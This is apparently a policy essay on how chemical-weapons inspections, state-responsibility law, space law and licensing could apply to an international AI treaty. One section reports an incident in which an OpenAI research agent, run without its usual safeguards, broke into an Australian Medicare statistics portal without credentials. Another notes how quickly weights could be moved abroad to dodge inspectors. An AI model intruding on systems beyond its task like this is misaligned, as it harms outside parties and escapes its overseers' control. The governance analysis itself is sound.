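The Fourth Amendment to the US Constitution protects businesses as well as homes from unreasonable searches. In *Marshall v. Barlow's* (1978), the Supreme Court held that workplace safety inspectors need a warrant if the owner refuses entry. The government can get that warrant without evidence of a violation if it chose the site under a neutral plan.

Congress followed this model in the Chemical Weapons Convention Implementation Act of 1998. The government must first ask the owner for consent. If the owner refuses a routine inspection, officials ask a judge for an administrative warrant. They must show that the treaty is in force and that the site is subject to inspection, and explain how the OPCW chose the site, what the inspectors will examine and when. The company need not be present when officials apply. Once the judge issues the warrant, blocking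 the inspection is unlawful. The act originally set a civil penalty of up to $25,000 for each violation, with each day counted as a separate violation. A company officer who knowingly obstructs an inspection can go to prison for up to a year.

A challenge inspection without consent requires a criminal search warrant, based on probable cause to suspect wrongdoing. A warrant could be difficult to get if the accusation came from a foreign intelligence service that would not show its evidence to an American judge. The Supreme Court read the act's criminal ban narrowly in *Bond v. United States* (2014), but that ban is separate from these inspection rules.

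Congress added protections for companies and for the government. A company can sue the United States if an OPCW employee reveals its confidential business information. No sample may leave the country for analysis, and the president may refuse any inspection that could threaten national security. Arms control specialists criticised the last two provisions because other governments could claim the same exceptions.

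### Why the manufacturers helped

The Chemical Manufacturers Association, the American industry's trade group, began advising US negotiators in the 1980s. European, Japanese and Australian companies also took part, and in 1989 industry representatives from many countries met officials at a conference in Canberra. More than a dozen governments ran trial inspections at chemical plants, including one at an Akzo plant in West Virginia. Negotiators learned from these trials how long a visit takes, which records are useful and which questions expose trade secrets.

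The companies had good reasons to help. Iraq's chemical attacks had embarrassed Western suppliers, and companies that stayed out of the talks would have had to follow rules that diplomats wrote. Since 2000, the treaty has also barred companies in states parties from trading Schedule 2 chemicals with countries outside it. During the Senate's debate in 1997, the association warned that American companies could lose up to $600 million in sales a year if the United States did not join. The Senate approved the convention by 74 votes to 26.

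The convention did not threaten the companies' own business. A thiodiglycol maker sells nothing to armies, so it loses no customers when governments ban mustard gas. It only has to do some paperwork and accept an occasional inspection.

### What the inspectors have found

Governments had declared 5,502 industrial facilities in 80 countries by the end of 2024, and 5,072 of them were large enough to inspect, according to the annual report on the convention by the OPCW (2025). About five in six of the declared sites make unlisted organic chemicals. The OPCW carried out 200 industry inspections that year:

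| Type of site | Inspectable sites | Inspections in 2024 | Average gap between visits at that rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Schedule 1 | 28 | 11 | 2.5 years |
| Schedule 2 | 229 | 42 | 5.5 years |
| Schedule 3 | 374 | 10 | 37 years |
| Other organic chemicals | 4,441 | 137 | 32 years |

The OPCW carried out 241 industry inspections a year from 2015 to 2019. The number fell to 82 in 2020 and 80 in 2021, during the pandemic, and has not fully recovered. The 200 inspections in 2024 took 2,223 inspector-days, or about 11 each, and only six involved sampling. According to UNODA, the OPCW carried out its 500th industry inspection in China in 2024, so Beijing has long accepted foreign inspectors at its chemical plants.

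None of the visits in 2024 ended with an "uncertainty", the OPCW's term for unresolved doubt about compliance. Eleven raised issues that needed further attention. In 108 cases the inspectors recommended adding information to the declaration, and mistakes in the paperwork sent three teams to plants that were not subject to inspection. The trade figures are worse. Exporting and importing governments both report large transfers, and their numbers for 2023 disagreed in 567 of 807 cases.

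A clean record at declared plants is weak evidence that nobody is cheating, because chemical weapons makers have worked elsewhere. The Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo made the sarin for its 1995 attack on the Tokyo subway at its own compound, before the convention was in force. Syria joined in 2013 and declared a stockpile, but hid parts of its programme for over a decade. The OPCW raised 26 problems with the Syrian declaration, and 19 were still open at the end of 2024. Industry inspections make it risky to divert chemicals from an ordinary factory. Governments depend on intelligence, defectors and challenge inspections to find hidden factories, but none has requested a challenge inspection.

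### The biological weapons protocol that failed

The Biological Weapons Convention, in force since 1975, has no inspectors. From 1995 its members negotiated a protocol to add some. The chairman, Tibor Tóth of Hungary, produced a complete text of about 210 pages in the spring of 2001. It would have required governments to declare biodefence programmes, high-containment laboratories and certain production plants. An international body would have visited some of these sites at random and investigated accusations. On 25 July 2001 the American negotiator, Donald Mahley, rejected the text and said amendments could not save it, and the talks collapsed within weeks.

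American drug companies had campaigned against routine visits. Their trade association, PhRMA, would accept inspections after a specific accusation but not random ones. Drug companies had more to lose from inspectors taking samples than chemical companies did. A drug maker's most valuable secret may be a strain of microbe, and a thief needs only a few cells to grow more. An inspector who took a drop of thiodiglycol from a chemical plant would learn nothing about how to make it cheaply.

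The lobbying explains only part of the failure. Europe also had large drug companies, yet the European Union supported the protocol. Britain had run practice visits at pharmaceutical sites in the 1990s and reported that managed access could protect the sites. Washington also wanted to shield its own biodefence work, some of it secret, and doubted that inspectors could catch someone who could grow a weapon in a small room and sterilise the equipment within hours. China, Iran and several other countries wanted the protocol to weaken Western export controls, and Washington refused.

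Industry had its greatest effect earlier, on the draft protocol. Under the 2001 text, the host government would have decided how much visitors could see, and most drug plants would have faced little risk of a random visit. American officials could then argue that the protocol was too weak to catch violators and still too intrusive for companies. I suspect that with PhRMA's support the text would have been stronger and harder to reject, though concern about biodefence secrets might have defeated it anyway. In CBW Magazine (2025), Malcolm Dando and Simon Whitby judge that governments are unlikely to strengthen the Biological Weapons Convention soon, and argue that any later attempt will need declarations, visits and inspections like those for chemicals.

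### Declaring and inspecting a training run

*Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues, 2025) names the Chemical Weapons Convention among its models for halting dangerous AI training. It would use training compute as the main trigger, because regulators can measure it before a model exists, and would add a registry of chips. For Schedule 2 chemicals, the convention sets the inspection threshold at ten times the declaration threshold. If an AI treaty copied that rule, developers might, for example, declare training runs above 10^25 FLOP, and inspectors could visit above 10^26.

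A frontier developer would tell its national authority about each large run it planned for the coming year. It would give the data centre's address, the number and type of chips, the expected compute and dates, and the general purpose. After the year ended, it would report what it had done. The data centre's owner would declare its chips and any customer renting more than a set amount, just as the ink maker declares the thiodiglycol it uses.

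Inspectors could then make a calculation like the one at the thiodiglycol plant. An Nvidia H100 chip can perform about 10^15 operations a second, and large training runs achieve perhaps 40% of that. At that rate, 30,000 chips working for 100 days would perform about 10^26 operations. If the developer had declared one run of 2 × 10^25 operations for that period, the run would account for only a fifth of the cluster's capacity. The inspectors would ask for records of how the remaining capacity was used.

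The answer might be innocent, because developers use the same chips to serve customers and run small experiments. Checking it is harder than checking a purchase ledger for ethylene oxide, since nothing physical leaves the building. In 2023, Yonadav Shavit proposed a method in which chips would regularly save a short digital fingerprint of the model weights they were working on. The developer would keep the full records, and inspectors would pick a few stretches of training and rerun them on a computer that both sides trust. If the results matched the fingerprints, that would show that the declared run had taken place as described. Nobody has yet used the method on a frontier model under inspection.

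Under managed access, a developer could keep its weights, code and training data on its own machines and give inspectors only the result of the check. The checking software could test only whether the run stayed under the limit, just as the chemists may test only for listed chemicals. A cloud company could hide the names of customers below the threshold.

The compute total and the dates are harder to protect. Chemical plants report on substances that any competent chemist can make, while competitors want to know the size and timing of a developer's next training run. Reporting in broad bands, as Schedule 3 producers do, would help, but the bands would have to be narrow near the threshold. A band from 10^25 to 10^27 would not show whether a run exceeded a limit of 10^26.

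If Congress passed a similar law for AI, an American developer that refused entry could face an administrative warrant. The national security exception would probably matter far more for AI than for chemicals. Few thiodiglycol plants do secret work, but several frontier developers have contracts with the US military, and a president could use those contracts to keep inspectors out of the most important clusters.

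### Where the comparison fails

An AI treaty body would have fewer sites to inspect than the OPCW, which spreads 200 visits a year over 5,000 sites. With the same budget, the AI body could visit each of the 50 largest data centres four times a year. A training run that needs a data centre of that size also takes weeks or months on a cluster that nobody can move, so 48 hours' notice would not be enough to hide the hardware.

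That would be enough time to hide a model. A model with a trillion parameters, stored at one byte each, takes up a terabyte, and a connection of 10 gigabits a second can send it abroad in about 13 minutes. The developer could then delete the original. Chemicals are harder to clean up. OPCW inspectors detected a Schedule 2 chemical at a Syrian research centre in November 2018, and six years later Syria had still not explained it well enough for them to close the matter. Inspections like the OPCW's could therefore check training much better than they could check who holds the finished weights.

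Chemical inspections also rely on the people who know what a plant does being at the plant. At a data centre, inspectors may meet only the engineers who look after power and cooling, while the team that started the computing run works for the tenant, an AI developer in another country. The host state would need a declaration from the building's owner, the developer's home state would need one from the developer, and someone would have to compare the two. After more than 25 years, governments still disagree on 70% of large chemical transfers, and chemicals are easier to measure than computing time.

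The convention's lists of chemicals, called schedules, change slowly. Even when nobody objects, a change takes about a year under the simplified procedure. The Executive Council has up to 90 days to consider it, followed by 90 days for objections and 180 days before it takes effect. States first used this procedure to add new chemicals in 2019, when they added the Novichok nerve agents. Soviet chemists had developed these agents decades earlier, and five people in England were poisoned with them in 2018. In November 2025 the director-general warned again that some new toxic chemicals fall outside the OPCW's verification.

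A compute threshold can become outdated within a year. Researchers at Epoch AI estimated in 2024 that the compute needed to train a language model to a given level of performance had been halving about every eight months, with a plausible range of 5 to 14. At that pace, a threshold that was right when the council took up a change would be nearly three times too high a year later, when the new one took effect. Al Ramiah and colleagues point to the EU's AI Act, which lets the European Commission adjust its threshold without a full vote in Parliament, and suggest that expert panels could use tests of model ability to decide on new figures. The states parties to an AI treaty would have to let a body like these change what they had agreed to.

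An AI treaty would probably get less help from industry than the Chemical Weapons Convention did. Chemical companies could support a ban on weapons they did not want to make, but a cap on training would restrict the product that frontier developers sell. In that respect the developers resemble the drug companies of the 1990s, and their model weights are as easy to copy as a drug maker's microbes are to grow. But governments have a stronger version of the trade rule that persuaded chemical manufacturers to support the convention. If countries outside the treaty could not buy advanced chips, developers there would be unable to build their next models.

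## When must a state answer for what a private company does?

Under the nuclear and chemical treaties, governments promise to impose certain rules on companies. No such treaty covers AI yet. A country harmed by a foreign developer's AI system therefore has to rely on general international law, which does not make a state answer for every company on its territory. A state may be responsible if the law treats the company's act as the state's own (attribution) or if the state did not make reasonable efforts to control the company (a failure of due diligence). Space law goes further, because a treaty makes states responsible for what private companies do in space.

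### The default rule

The rules on attribution are in the International Law Commission's *Draft articles on Responsibility of States for Internationally Wrongful Acts* (2001). The articles are not a treaty, but courts treat most of them as customary law. Under Article 2, a state commits a wrongful act when conduct attributable to it breaches one of its international obligations.

The commission noted that a state could in theory answer for everyone linked to it by nationality, residence or incorporation. International law avoids this because it aims to limit states' responsibility to what they do as organisations, and to respect the independence of people acting on their own account. Unless a state has given a specific undertaking, it answers only for the kinds of conduct listed in the articles. Articles 5, 8 and 11 matter most for companies.

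Article 5 covers a company that the law has empowered to exercise governmental authority. The commission's example is a railway company with police powers. The state answers for how the company uses those powers, but not for how it sells tickets. If a government gave an AI company the legal power to decide visa applications, the state would probably answer for those decisions, but not for the chatbot the company sells to the public.

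Article 8 covers a company that acts on a state's instructions, or under its direction or control. A government that hired an AI developer to break into a foreign network would answer for the break-in. State ownership alone is not enough. In one case, a tribunal did not attribute a state-owned Iranian oil company's seizure of property to Iran because nobody had proved that the government used its ownership to direct the seizure. By the same reasoning, the stakes that state-backed funds hold in Zhipu would not make China responsible for everything Zhipu does.

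Article 11 covers conduct that a state later acknowledges and adopts as its own. After militants seized the US embassy in Tehran in 1979, the International Court of Justice (ICJ) held that the occupation became an act of Iran once Ayatollah Khomeini and other authorities approved it and decided to continue it. Approval alone is usually not enough, because the government must identify the conduct and make it its own.

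AI agents, systems that carry out tasks with little human supervision, complicate Article 8 because they may do things that nobody told them to do. The commission's commentary covers a similar problem with human contractors. A state that gives lawful instructions does not generally take on the risk that the contractor will carry them out unlawfully. If the contractor oversteps, the test is whether the unlawful act was incidental to the mission or clearly went beyond it. But a state that had effective control of the operation answers for it even if someone ignored particular instructions. A government that closely supervised an agent's hacking operation could therefore not avoid responsibility by claiming that the agent disobeyed, though one that had only bought a research service probably could.

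### How much control is enough

In the 1980s the United States armed, trained and financed the contras, rebels who were fighting Nicaragua's government. Nicaragua sued, and in 1986 the ICJ held the United States responsible for its own support of the rebels but refused to treat all their conduct as American. The contras depended heavily on the United States, but even general control over them was not enough. Nicaragua had to prove that the United States had "effective control" of the particular operations in which the contras had committed abuses.

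In 1999 the appeals judges of the UN war crimes tribunal for the former Yugoslavia used a looser test in the case of Duško Tadić, a Bosnian Serb. They had to decide whether the war in Bosnia was international, which depended on how closely Belgrade controlled the Bosnian Serb forces. They held that "overall control" was enough for an organised armed group. The state had to help plan and supervise the group's military operations, not just finance and equip it, but it did not have to direct each operation.

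The ICJ (2007) had to choose between the tests when Bosnia sued Serbia over the killing of more than 7,000 men and boys at Srebrenica in July 1995. It kept the effective control test. Belgrade had paid and supplied the Bosnian Serb army, but Bosnia could not prove that Belgrade had directed the massacre. The judges thought that the *Tadić* test had been useful for a different question but would stretch state responsibility too far.

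Judge Awn Al-Khasawneh dissented, preferring the overall control test where a state and an armed group share the aim of committing international crimes. Cassese, who had sat on the *Tadić* bench, also criticised the ruling in *The Nicaragua and Tadić Tests Revisited in Light of the ICJ Judgment* (2007). He argued that the *Tadić* judges had meant overall control as a general rule for organised armed groups.

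The dispute matters little for ordinary AI companies, because neither test would cover them. The overall control test was designed for armed groups with a chain of command, and even for them, state funding and equipment are not enough to meet it. A developer with large government contracts and cheap public land for its data centres would still be acting on its own behalf.

The court nonetheless held that Serbia had broken its duty to prevent genocide, because it had influence over the Bosnian Serb leaders and did not use it. Bosnia could win on this point without showing that the killings were Serbia's own acts. But Bosnia received no compensation, because the judges could not conclude that Serbia would have prevented the massacre if it had tried.

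### Answering for a failure to regulate

Due diligence is a state's duty to make reasonable efforts to stop private actors under its jurisdiction from causing certain harms. A state that breaks this duty answers for its own failure. The leading cases are about pollution, and they have gradually clarified what a government must do about private firms.

The *Trail Smelter* arbitration concerned a private Canadian company whose smelter in British Columbia sent sulphur dioxide over farms and forests in Washington State. Canada agreed in 1935 to submit the dispute to a tribunal, which in 1938 awarded the United States $78,000 for damage since 1932. In 1941 the tribunal held that no state may permit the use of its territory to cause serious injury by fumes in another state, if there is "clear and convincing evidence" of the injury. Canada had to ensure that the smelter complied, and the tribunal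 limited the smelter's emissions and required it to keep records. The case is a weaker precedent than its fame suggests because Canada had already agreed in 1935 to pay for the damage.

*Pulp Mills*, which the ICJ decided in 2010, concerned a Finnish company's mill on the Uruguayan bank of a river that forms the border with Argentina. The court held that a government must adopt suitable rules, enforce them with some vigilance, monitor private operators, and assess the environmental impact of any project that may cause significant harm across the border. It found that Uruguay had breached a river treaty by authorising the mill without first notifying Argentina. But Argentina had not proved that the mill polluted the river, so it won only a declaration of the breach, and the mill stayed open.

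A company needs a state to sponsor it before it can get a deep-sea mining contract. In 2011 the seabed chamber of the International Tribunal for the Law of the Sea gave an advisory opinion on the sponsoring state's duties. The state must make its best efforts to ensure that the company obeys the rules. It must adopt laws and administrative measures to do this, and a contract with the company cannot replace them. The standard is stricter for riskier activities. A state that has taken all the necessary measures is not liable, even if the company causes damage and cannot pay for it.

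The chamber also wanted to discourage companies from setting up in countries with weak rules, so it held that rich and poor sponsoring states have the same basic duties. An AI developer could similarly choose a country because its rules are weak.

The ICJ gave the most detailed account in its climate advisory opinion of 23 July 2025. The court held that states must have rules for both private and public operators, with effective monitoring and enforcement. The standard rises as scientific knowledge improves and is higher for states with greater capabilities. A state may not ignore plausible signs of danger just because the science is uncertain. It should assess the risks of major projects and, where necessary, notify and consult other states.

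Some governments had argued that they could not be responsible for private emissions because those emissions were not attributable to them. The court answered that the wrongful act would be the state's own failure to regulate, so the company's conduct need not be attributable to the state. Even granting a licence to explore for fossil fuels may be part of such an act. A government that licensed an AI training run despite clear warnings could face a similar argument.

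The opinion is not binding and, according to a commentary from the University of Auckland, gives private actors relatively little attention. It also rests on a duty to protect the environment. The ICJ stated a wider principle in the *Corfu Channel* case of 1949, which concerned British warships that struck mines in Albanian waters. It held that a state may not knowingly allow its territory to be used for acts contrary to the rights of other states. Governments disagree about how far that principle applies to computer networks.

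### The Medicare portal

In June 2026 an OpenAI agent broke into an Australian government website. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs the events from emails and text messages that a minister later gave to parliament. OpenAI was running the agent internally, without the usual safeguards on its public models, and had asked it to research medical spending. The agent first tried to get non-public data from a national health research institute, but failed. It then turned to a portal that publishes statistics about Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme.

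| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| 19 June, about 4–5 am in Canberra (18 June in the United States) | The agent gets into the portal and retrieves public and non-public files |
| By 12 August | OpenAI's security team records the incident after reviewing past runs |
| 10 September | OpenAI emails an address that takes cybersecurity tips from the public |
| 11 September | Staff at Services Australia, which runs Medicare, find the email |
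| 15 September | They confirm the vulnerability |
| About 19 September | The prime minister's office and the national cybersecurity officials learn of it |
| 23 September | Prime Minister Anthony Albanese discusses the breach with reporters in New York |

Australia therefore heard nothing for 83 days, including at least 29 days after OpenAI recorded the incident. According to the company's email, the agent got the server to carry out its instructions without an account or password. It read parts of program files and settings, and created a small test file. OpenAI found no evidence that the agent had seen patient records. BOL News' *OpenAI AI agent gains unauthorized access to Australian health portal* reports that the portal held only aggregated statistics.

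If Australia wanted to claim that the intrusion was an act of the United States, it could not rely on Article 5, because OpenAI is not part of the US government and research on medical spending is not a use of governmental authority. Under Article 8, Australia would need evidence that American officials had ordered, directed or controlled this particular operation, and nothing public suggests that they did. OpenAI's military contracts would not change this, because a contract for one job does not give the government control over another. Under Article 11, the US government would have to adopt the intrusion as its own, and it has no reason to.

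Even if Australia could attribute the intrusion, it would still have to show that the act broke a rule that binds states. Governments disagree about whether entering another state's computers without permission is unlawful in itself. France holds that unauthorised entry by a state may violate sovereignty, while Britain denies that a specific rule of this kind exists for cyberspace. The ban on intervening in another state's affairs is better established, but it applies only to coercion, and the agent was just looking for data.

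Due diligence avoids the problem of attribution, but Australia would have to establish each of these points:

1. **The United States had a binding duty to prevent this kind of harm.** Under a norm that a UN expert group agreed in 2015, states should not knowingly let anyone use their territory for internationally wrongful acts through computer networks. The norm is voluntary, and on a literal reading it may not cover private companies, since it is normally states that commit such acts. Australia has gone further and said that a state that knows of such an act and can stop it should take reasonable steps to do so. Britain has said that there is not yet enough practice to establish a binding rule.

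2. **Washington knew, or should have known, of the danger.** Nothing public shows that US officials knew about the agent in June, and the intrusion was over long before OpenAI recorded it. Australia could still argue that officials should have foreseen the risk of letting capable agents use the internet during training. It would rely on the ICJ's view that a diligent state does not ignore plausible signs of danger. The argument would be stronger for a second intrusion, because Washington now knows about the first.

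3. **The United States did not take reasonable measures.** No federal law required OpenAI to get a licence for the agent, or to tell Australia about the breach. The United States would answer that the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act already makes hacking a crime, even against many computers abroad. But the act punishes intentional access, and OpenAI says that its models did things it had not intended.

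4. **The failure caused serious harm.** *Trail Smelter* required injury of serious consequence, while the files here were mostly technical and the statistics aggregated. Australia could count the cost of its investigation. It would still have to show that a stricter American law would probably have stopped the agent, and Serbia escaped paying compensation on a similar point. Its own lapses could also reduce any award, since the portal was vulnerable and officials overlooked OpenAI's email for more than a day.

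5. **A court could hear the case.** The United States withdrew its general acceptance of the ICJ's jurisdiction in 1985, while Nicaragua's case was under way. Australia would need American consent or a treaty that sends such disputes to the court.

The second and third points are easier to argue than the fourth and fifth, and Australia could use them in diplomacy without going to court. It could ask Washington to require companies to report such breaches promptly. Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026) reports that Albanese took his "extreme concern" to Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive. That made sense, because the company had the records and could change how it ran its agents. But Altman cannot accept responsibility on behalf of the United States. The incident channel that Washington announced with Beijing in September 2026 does not help either,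 because Australia is not part of it.

### Why space law is different

If the agent had been a satellite, Article VI of the Outer Space Treaty of 1967 would have removed much of Australia's difficulty. It makes states parties internationally responsible for "national activities in outer space", whether government agencies or private entities carry them out, and requires states to ensure that these activities comply with the treaty. Private activities require "authorization and continuing supervision" by the appropriate state. The International Law Commission allowed for specific undertakings like this as exceptions to its default rule.

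The clause was a compromise between the Soviet Union and the United States. In 1962 the Soviet Union proposed that only states should operate in space. The United States refused because it wanted private companies to run communications satellites, and AT&T launched one that July. The two countries agreed that private companies could operate in space, but that a government would be responsible for each one.

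Under Article VI a government can be responsible for a company's actions even when the company defies it. In 2017 the American start-up Swarm Technologies asked the Federal Communications Commission to license four small satellites. The commission refused because it doubted that satellites so small could be tracked reliably. Swarm launched them anyway in January 2018, on an Indian rocket, and later paid a $900,000 penalty. If the satellites had broken the treaty's rules, the United States could not have used Swarm's lack of a licence as a defence.

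The Liability Convention of 1972 adds rules on compensation. Claims go against the launching state, meaning any state that launches an object, procures the launch, or provides the territory or facility for it. If there are several launching states, the victim may claim the whole sum from any one of them. The launching state is liable without proof of fault for damage on the ground or to aircraft in flight, but for damage in space the victim has to prove fault.

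States have made only one formal claim under the convention. In January 1978 the Soviet satellite *Cosmos 954*, which carried a nuclear reactor, broke up over northern Canada and scattered radioactive debris. Canada asked for about C$6 million, mostly for search and clean-up costs, and in 1981 the Soviet Union agreed to pay C$3 million. The satellite belonged to a government, so no formal claim has tested the convention's rules on a private company's accident.

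### Would the same clause work for AI?

If an AI treaty made each state party responsible for its companies' frontier AI activities and required it to authorise and supervise them, Australia would no longer need to show that officials had controlled OpenAI or been careless. It would still need a rule that the agent had broken, such as a ban on AI systems entering other governments' networks without permission. Article VI has the same limit, because it makes a state answer for private conduct without defining what conduct is wrongful.

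Governments can practically authorise and supervise frontier developers because there are few of them, as there were few space companies in the 1960s. A government that had to answer for its developers would also have a reason to inspect them, set conditions and require them to carry insurance. The United States does this for space launches, where a company needs a federal licence and normally has to insure against damage to third parties.

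The drafters of an AI treaty would have to say which activities belong to which state. The Outer Space Treaty never did this, because it left "national activities" undefined. The drafters could copy the Liability Convention and hold several states jointly responsible, such as the developer's home state and the state that hosts the data centre. The victim would then not have to work out which state was more to blame.

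Copies of model weights are harder to deal with. The state that registers a satellite keeps jurisdiction over it in orbit, but nobody can keep track of published weights that way. If the clause covered every later use of them, France would answer for whatever anyone did with a Mistral model, although French officials could not supervise those users. A narrower clause could cover training runs and the systems that developers operate themselves, including agents they test internally. It would cover the Medicare agent. The home state would still owe due diligence over others' misuse of published weights, and would have to regulate the decision to publish them.

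The Liability Convention's definition of damage would also need to change. It covers death, injury, impaired health and damage to property, so an agent that copied confidential files and left the server working might cause no damage under the convention. Canada's claim for search costs suggests that an AI treaty could make the responsible state pay for investigation and repair, even when nobody could put a price on the stolen information.

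Strict liability works best when the victim can identify the source. Canada had fragments of *Cosmos 954* on its territory, and the Soviet Union had already given other governments some information about the satellite's reactor. Australia, by contrast, did not notice the OpenAI agent until the company wrote to the Australian government. If each disclosure could make a company's government liable for damages, officials and companies would both have a reason to keep quiet. An AI clause would therefore need to require incident reports within days and set a penalty for silence larger than the cost of admitting the breach.

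Governments would probably accept a duty to authorise and supervise companies sooner than strict liability. In 1967 both superpowers launched rockets, so each could expect to be a victim as well as a defendant. Liability for AI would be less evenly shared, because the United States hosts most of the computing power and would face most of the claims. It might still agree to liability with a cap, or only for serious harm, if China accepted the same terms. A duty to authorise and supervise would burden it less, but a country in Australia's position would again have to prove that the supervision had been inadequate.

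## Could licensing bring private AI developers under a treaty?

Governments usually authorise and supervise risky private activities by licensing them. A licence is a government permission with conditions, and the activity is illegal without it. The United States already uses licences to apply IAEA safeguards to private uranium plants. No government licenses frontier training runs today, but states parties to an AI treaty could use licences to apply its rules to frontier developers in the same way.

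### How a licence could carry a treaty promise

Suppose states agree in a treaty to prohibit training runs above 10^27 FLOP and to let inspectors check any run above 10^26. One of them passes a law that makes it a crime to start a run above 10^26 without a licence. A developer applies for a licence for a run of 4 × 10^26 FLOP and names the data centre, the chips and the dates. The regulator grants it on condition that the developer stays below the compute figure in its application, keeps the weights on listed machines, reports serious incidents within three days and admits the treaty body's inspectors.

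Halfway through, the developer wants to continue to 1.2 × 10^27. It has to ask for a change to its licence, and the regulator has to refuse because the state has promised to prohibit runs of that size. If the developer carries on anyway, the regulator can suspend the licence at once. The law could also make it an offence for the data centre's owner to keep supplying computing power.

An ordinary criminal ban could set the same limit, but with a licence the regulator learns about the run before it starts and can stop it without first proving a crime in court. If the law allows, the regulator can also change the licence conditions when the states parties lower the limit, without a new vote in parliament.

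Losing a licence is a much weaker penalty once the model has been trained. The regulator can forbid the developer to run the model, but it cannot recall weights that the developer has published. The treaty body has no power over the licence. If a government will not suspend the licence of its most valuable company, the other states have to take the matter up with that government.

### What should need a licence

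| What needs a licence | Possible trigger | What the rule would cover | What it would miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training run | Planned training compute | Very large runs, before the model exists | Small, efficient models and abilities added later |
| Model | Release to the public | Dangerous abilities that testers can find, whatever the training compute | Use inside the company before release |
| Data centre | Number of chips or power capacity | The sites where large runs take place, whoever the tenant is | Runs spread over smaller sites, and what each tenant does |
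| Chips | Purchase or export above a set number | Developers that are still building up capacity | Chips already sold or smuggled |
| Company | Annual spending on AI research | Security, staff, internal use and every model the company has | Developers that spend less, and thieves who copy weights |

Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025), in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, argue for regulating the companies that develop frontier AI. Their sample rule would apply to anyone who spent more than $1 billion on general-purpose AI research and development in the previous calendar year, or plans to in the current one. They don't specify what a covered company would have to do, so a legislature could require a licence or something much lighter.

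Some writers compare AI developers with banks. American regulators approve medicines product by product, because a drug seldom becomes more dangerous after it leaves the factory. But a failure in a bank's procedures can make a safe financial product risky overnight. Similarly, an AI developer might let a foreign government steal a powerful training method, or fail to notice an employee sabotaging its safety systems. A licence for one training run would not address either problem.

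Ball and Ramakrishnan also point to California's SB 1047, which would have covered models trained with more than 10^26 FLOP at a cost of at least $100 million. The governor vetoed it in September 2024. That month OpenAI released o1, a model that works through a problem at length before answering, and a smaller version called o1-mini. The smaller model outperformed many frontier models at mathematics and coding but almost certainly fell below the bill's threshold.

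A spending trigger has weaknesses of its own. DeepSeek reported spending less than $6 million on the final training run of its V3 model in 2024, excluding earlier research and the cost of the hardware. A treaty body would also find spending difficult to check, since a developer can spread it over subsidiaries in several countries. The computing power used in a training run is easier to check because inspectors can count the chips.

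A treaty could require each large developer both to hold a company licence, with duties on security and internal use, and to get separate approval for any run above a compute threshold. Ball and Ramakrishnan consider a related combination, in which one large model triggers rules that apply to the whole company.

### Belfield's plan: approval, inspection and chips

Belfield starts with national rules that tighten over time. At first a developer would only have to notify its government of a frontier training run. Later it would submit a safety case, a structured argument with evidence that the run is acceptably safe, as nuclear plant operators do. Eventually the regulator might have to approve the run in advance, as regulators already do for rocket launches and some high-risk biological experiments. The regulator could also decide whether the developer may release the model, and ask for more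 tests or safeguards first.

An International AI Agency would write common standards and check that companies and governments followed them. It could begin by comparing what companies had published with what they did, then monitor chips remotely, and finally visit the largest data centres. To protect trade secrets, inspectors could check a random sample of chips only for signs that someone had tampered with the monitoring.

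Under Belfield's plan, a government could deny chips to a developer that refused oversight. Under a "Secure Chips Agreement", states would also stop exporting large quantities of the best chips to any country that did not meet the agency's standards. Belfield takes this from Article III of the Non-Proliferation Treaty, which restricts nuclear exports to countries without safeguards. He thinks the threat of losing chips would last because chips go out of date within a few years, so a country could not rely on a stockpile. A chip registry could start with reports from Nvidia, TSMC, Alphabet, Amazon, Microsoft and Meta.

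Belfield expects some countries to resent the agreement, as many resent the nuclear treaty's division between countries that may have nuclear weapons and those that may not. He also expects it to encourage smuggling and domestic chipmaking. But he argues that American export controls already do this, and that his agreement would at least give China a way to regain access to chips. Even so, he thinks an agency of US allies, without China, is more likely.

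That would leave out one of the two countries that matter most, and the plan offers little leverage over the other, the United States. The United States designs most of the chips, but Taiwan makes them with Dutch machines. The Taiwanese and Dutch governments could in theory cut off American developers, but both depend heavily on American military protection. Threatening to cut off chips would work much better against a country such as the United Arab Emirates, which imports its chips and might otherwise attract developers with lax rules.

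### Certifying countries instead of companies

An international body could also leave each government to regulate its own companies and assess only the governments. Trager, Harack and colleagues (2023), in *International Governance of Civilian AI*, propose an International AI Organization that would certify that a country's AI rules meet international standards. Certified countries would ban imports of goods whose supply chains include AI from uncertified countries, and could refuse to sell those countries specialised chips.

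Trager, Kreps and Harack argue in *Proposing an International Governance Regime for Civilian AI* that a few major countries could set up such a regime, and that others would join to avoid losing trade. The proposal excludes systems that states build for military or intelligence purposes.

Civil aviation already works roughly this way. Under the 1944 Chicago Convention, each state licenses its own pilots and certifies its own airlines and aircraft. Other states must recognise certificates and licences for aircraft and crews if the issuing state's requirements meet the minimum standards set by the International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), a UN agency.

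Since 1999 ICAO has audited the governments that issue the licences. Its auditors look at eight "critical elements" of a national system, including aviation law, inspector training, licensing, surveillance of licence holders and how the state deals with safety problems. ICAO's *Report on the Universal Safety Oversight Audit Programme*, which covers 2022 to 2024, describes a standard list of 790 questions. A state's score is the percentage of applicable questions on which the auditors accept its evidence. Each failure produces a finding, which stays open until the state fixes the problem and ICAO verifies the evidence.

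By January 2025 ICAO had audited 187 countries, which oversee 99% of international air traffic. The average score was 68.67% at the end of 2024, up from 62.47% ten years earlier.

ICAO cannot fine a government or ground an airline. The consequences of poor oversight come from other countries, above all the United States. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) began assessing foreign regulators after a foreign airliner crashed in New York in 1990. It uses the same eight elements as ICAO, and its *International Aviation Safety Assessment (IASA) Program* judges "a country's ability, not the ability of individual air carriers".

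A country that fails the FAA's safety assessment goes into Category 2. Its airlines may keep their existing flights to the United States under closer surveillance but cannot add new ones, according to the FAA's *IASA Results Definitions*. The Flight Safety Foundation reported that Costa Rica dropped into Category 2 in 2019. It was back in Category 1 by April 2025, when the FAA's *International Aviation Safety Assessment (IASA) Program* (2025) still listed Bangladesh and the joint authority of six Eastern Caribbean states in Category 2. The FAA also downgraded Russia in 2022, but this changed little because the United States had already closed its airspace to Russian aircraft (FAA, 2022).

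A careful airline can therefore lose business because its government supervises badly, so it has a reason to press for a better regulator. An AI developer in an uncertified country would be in the same position.

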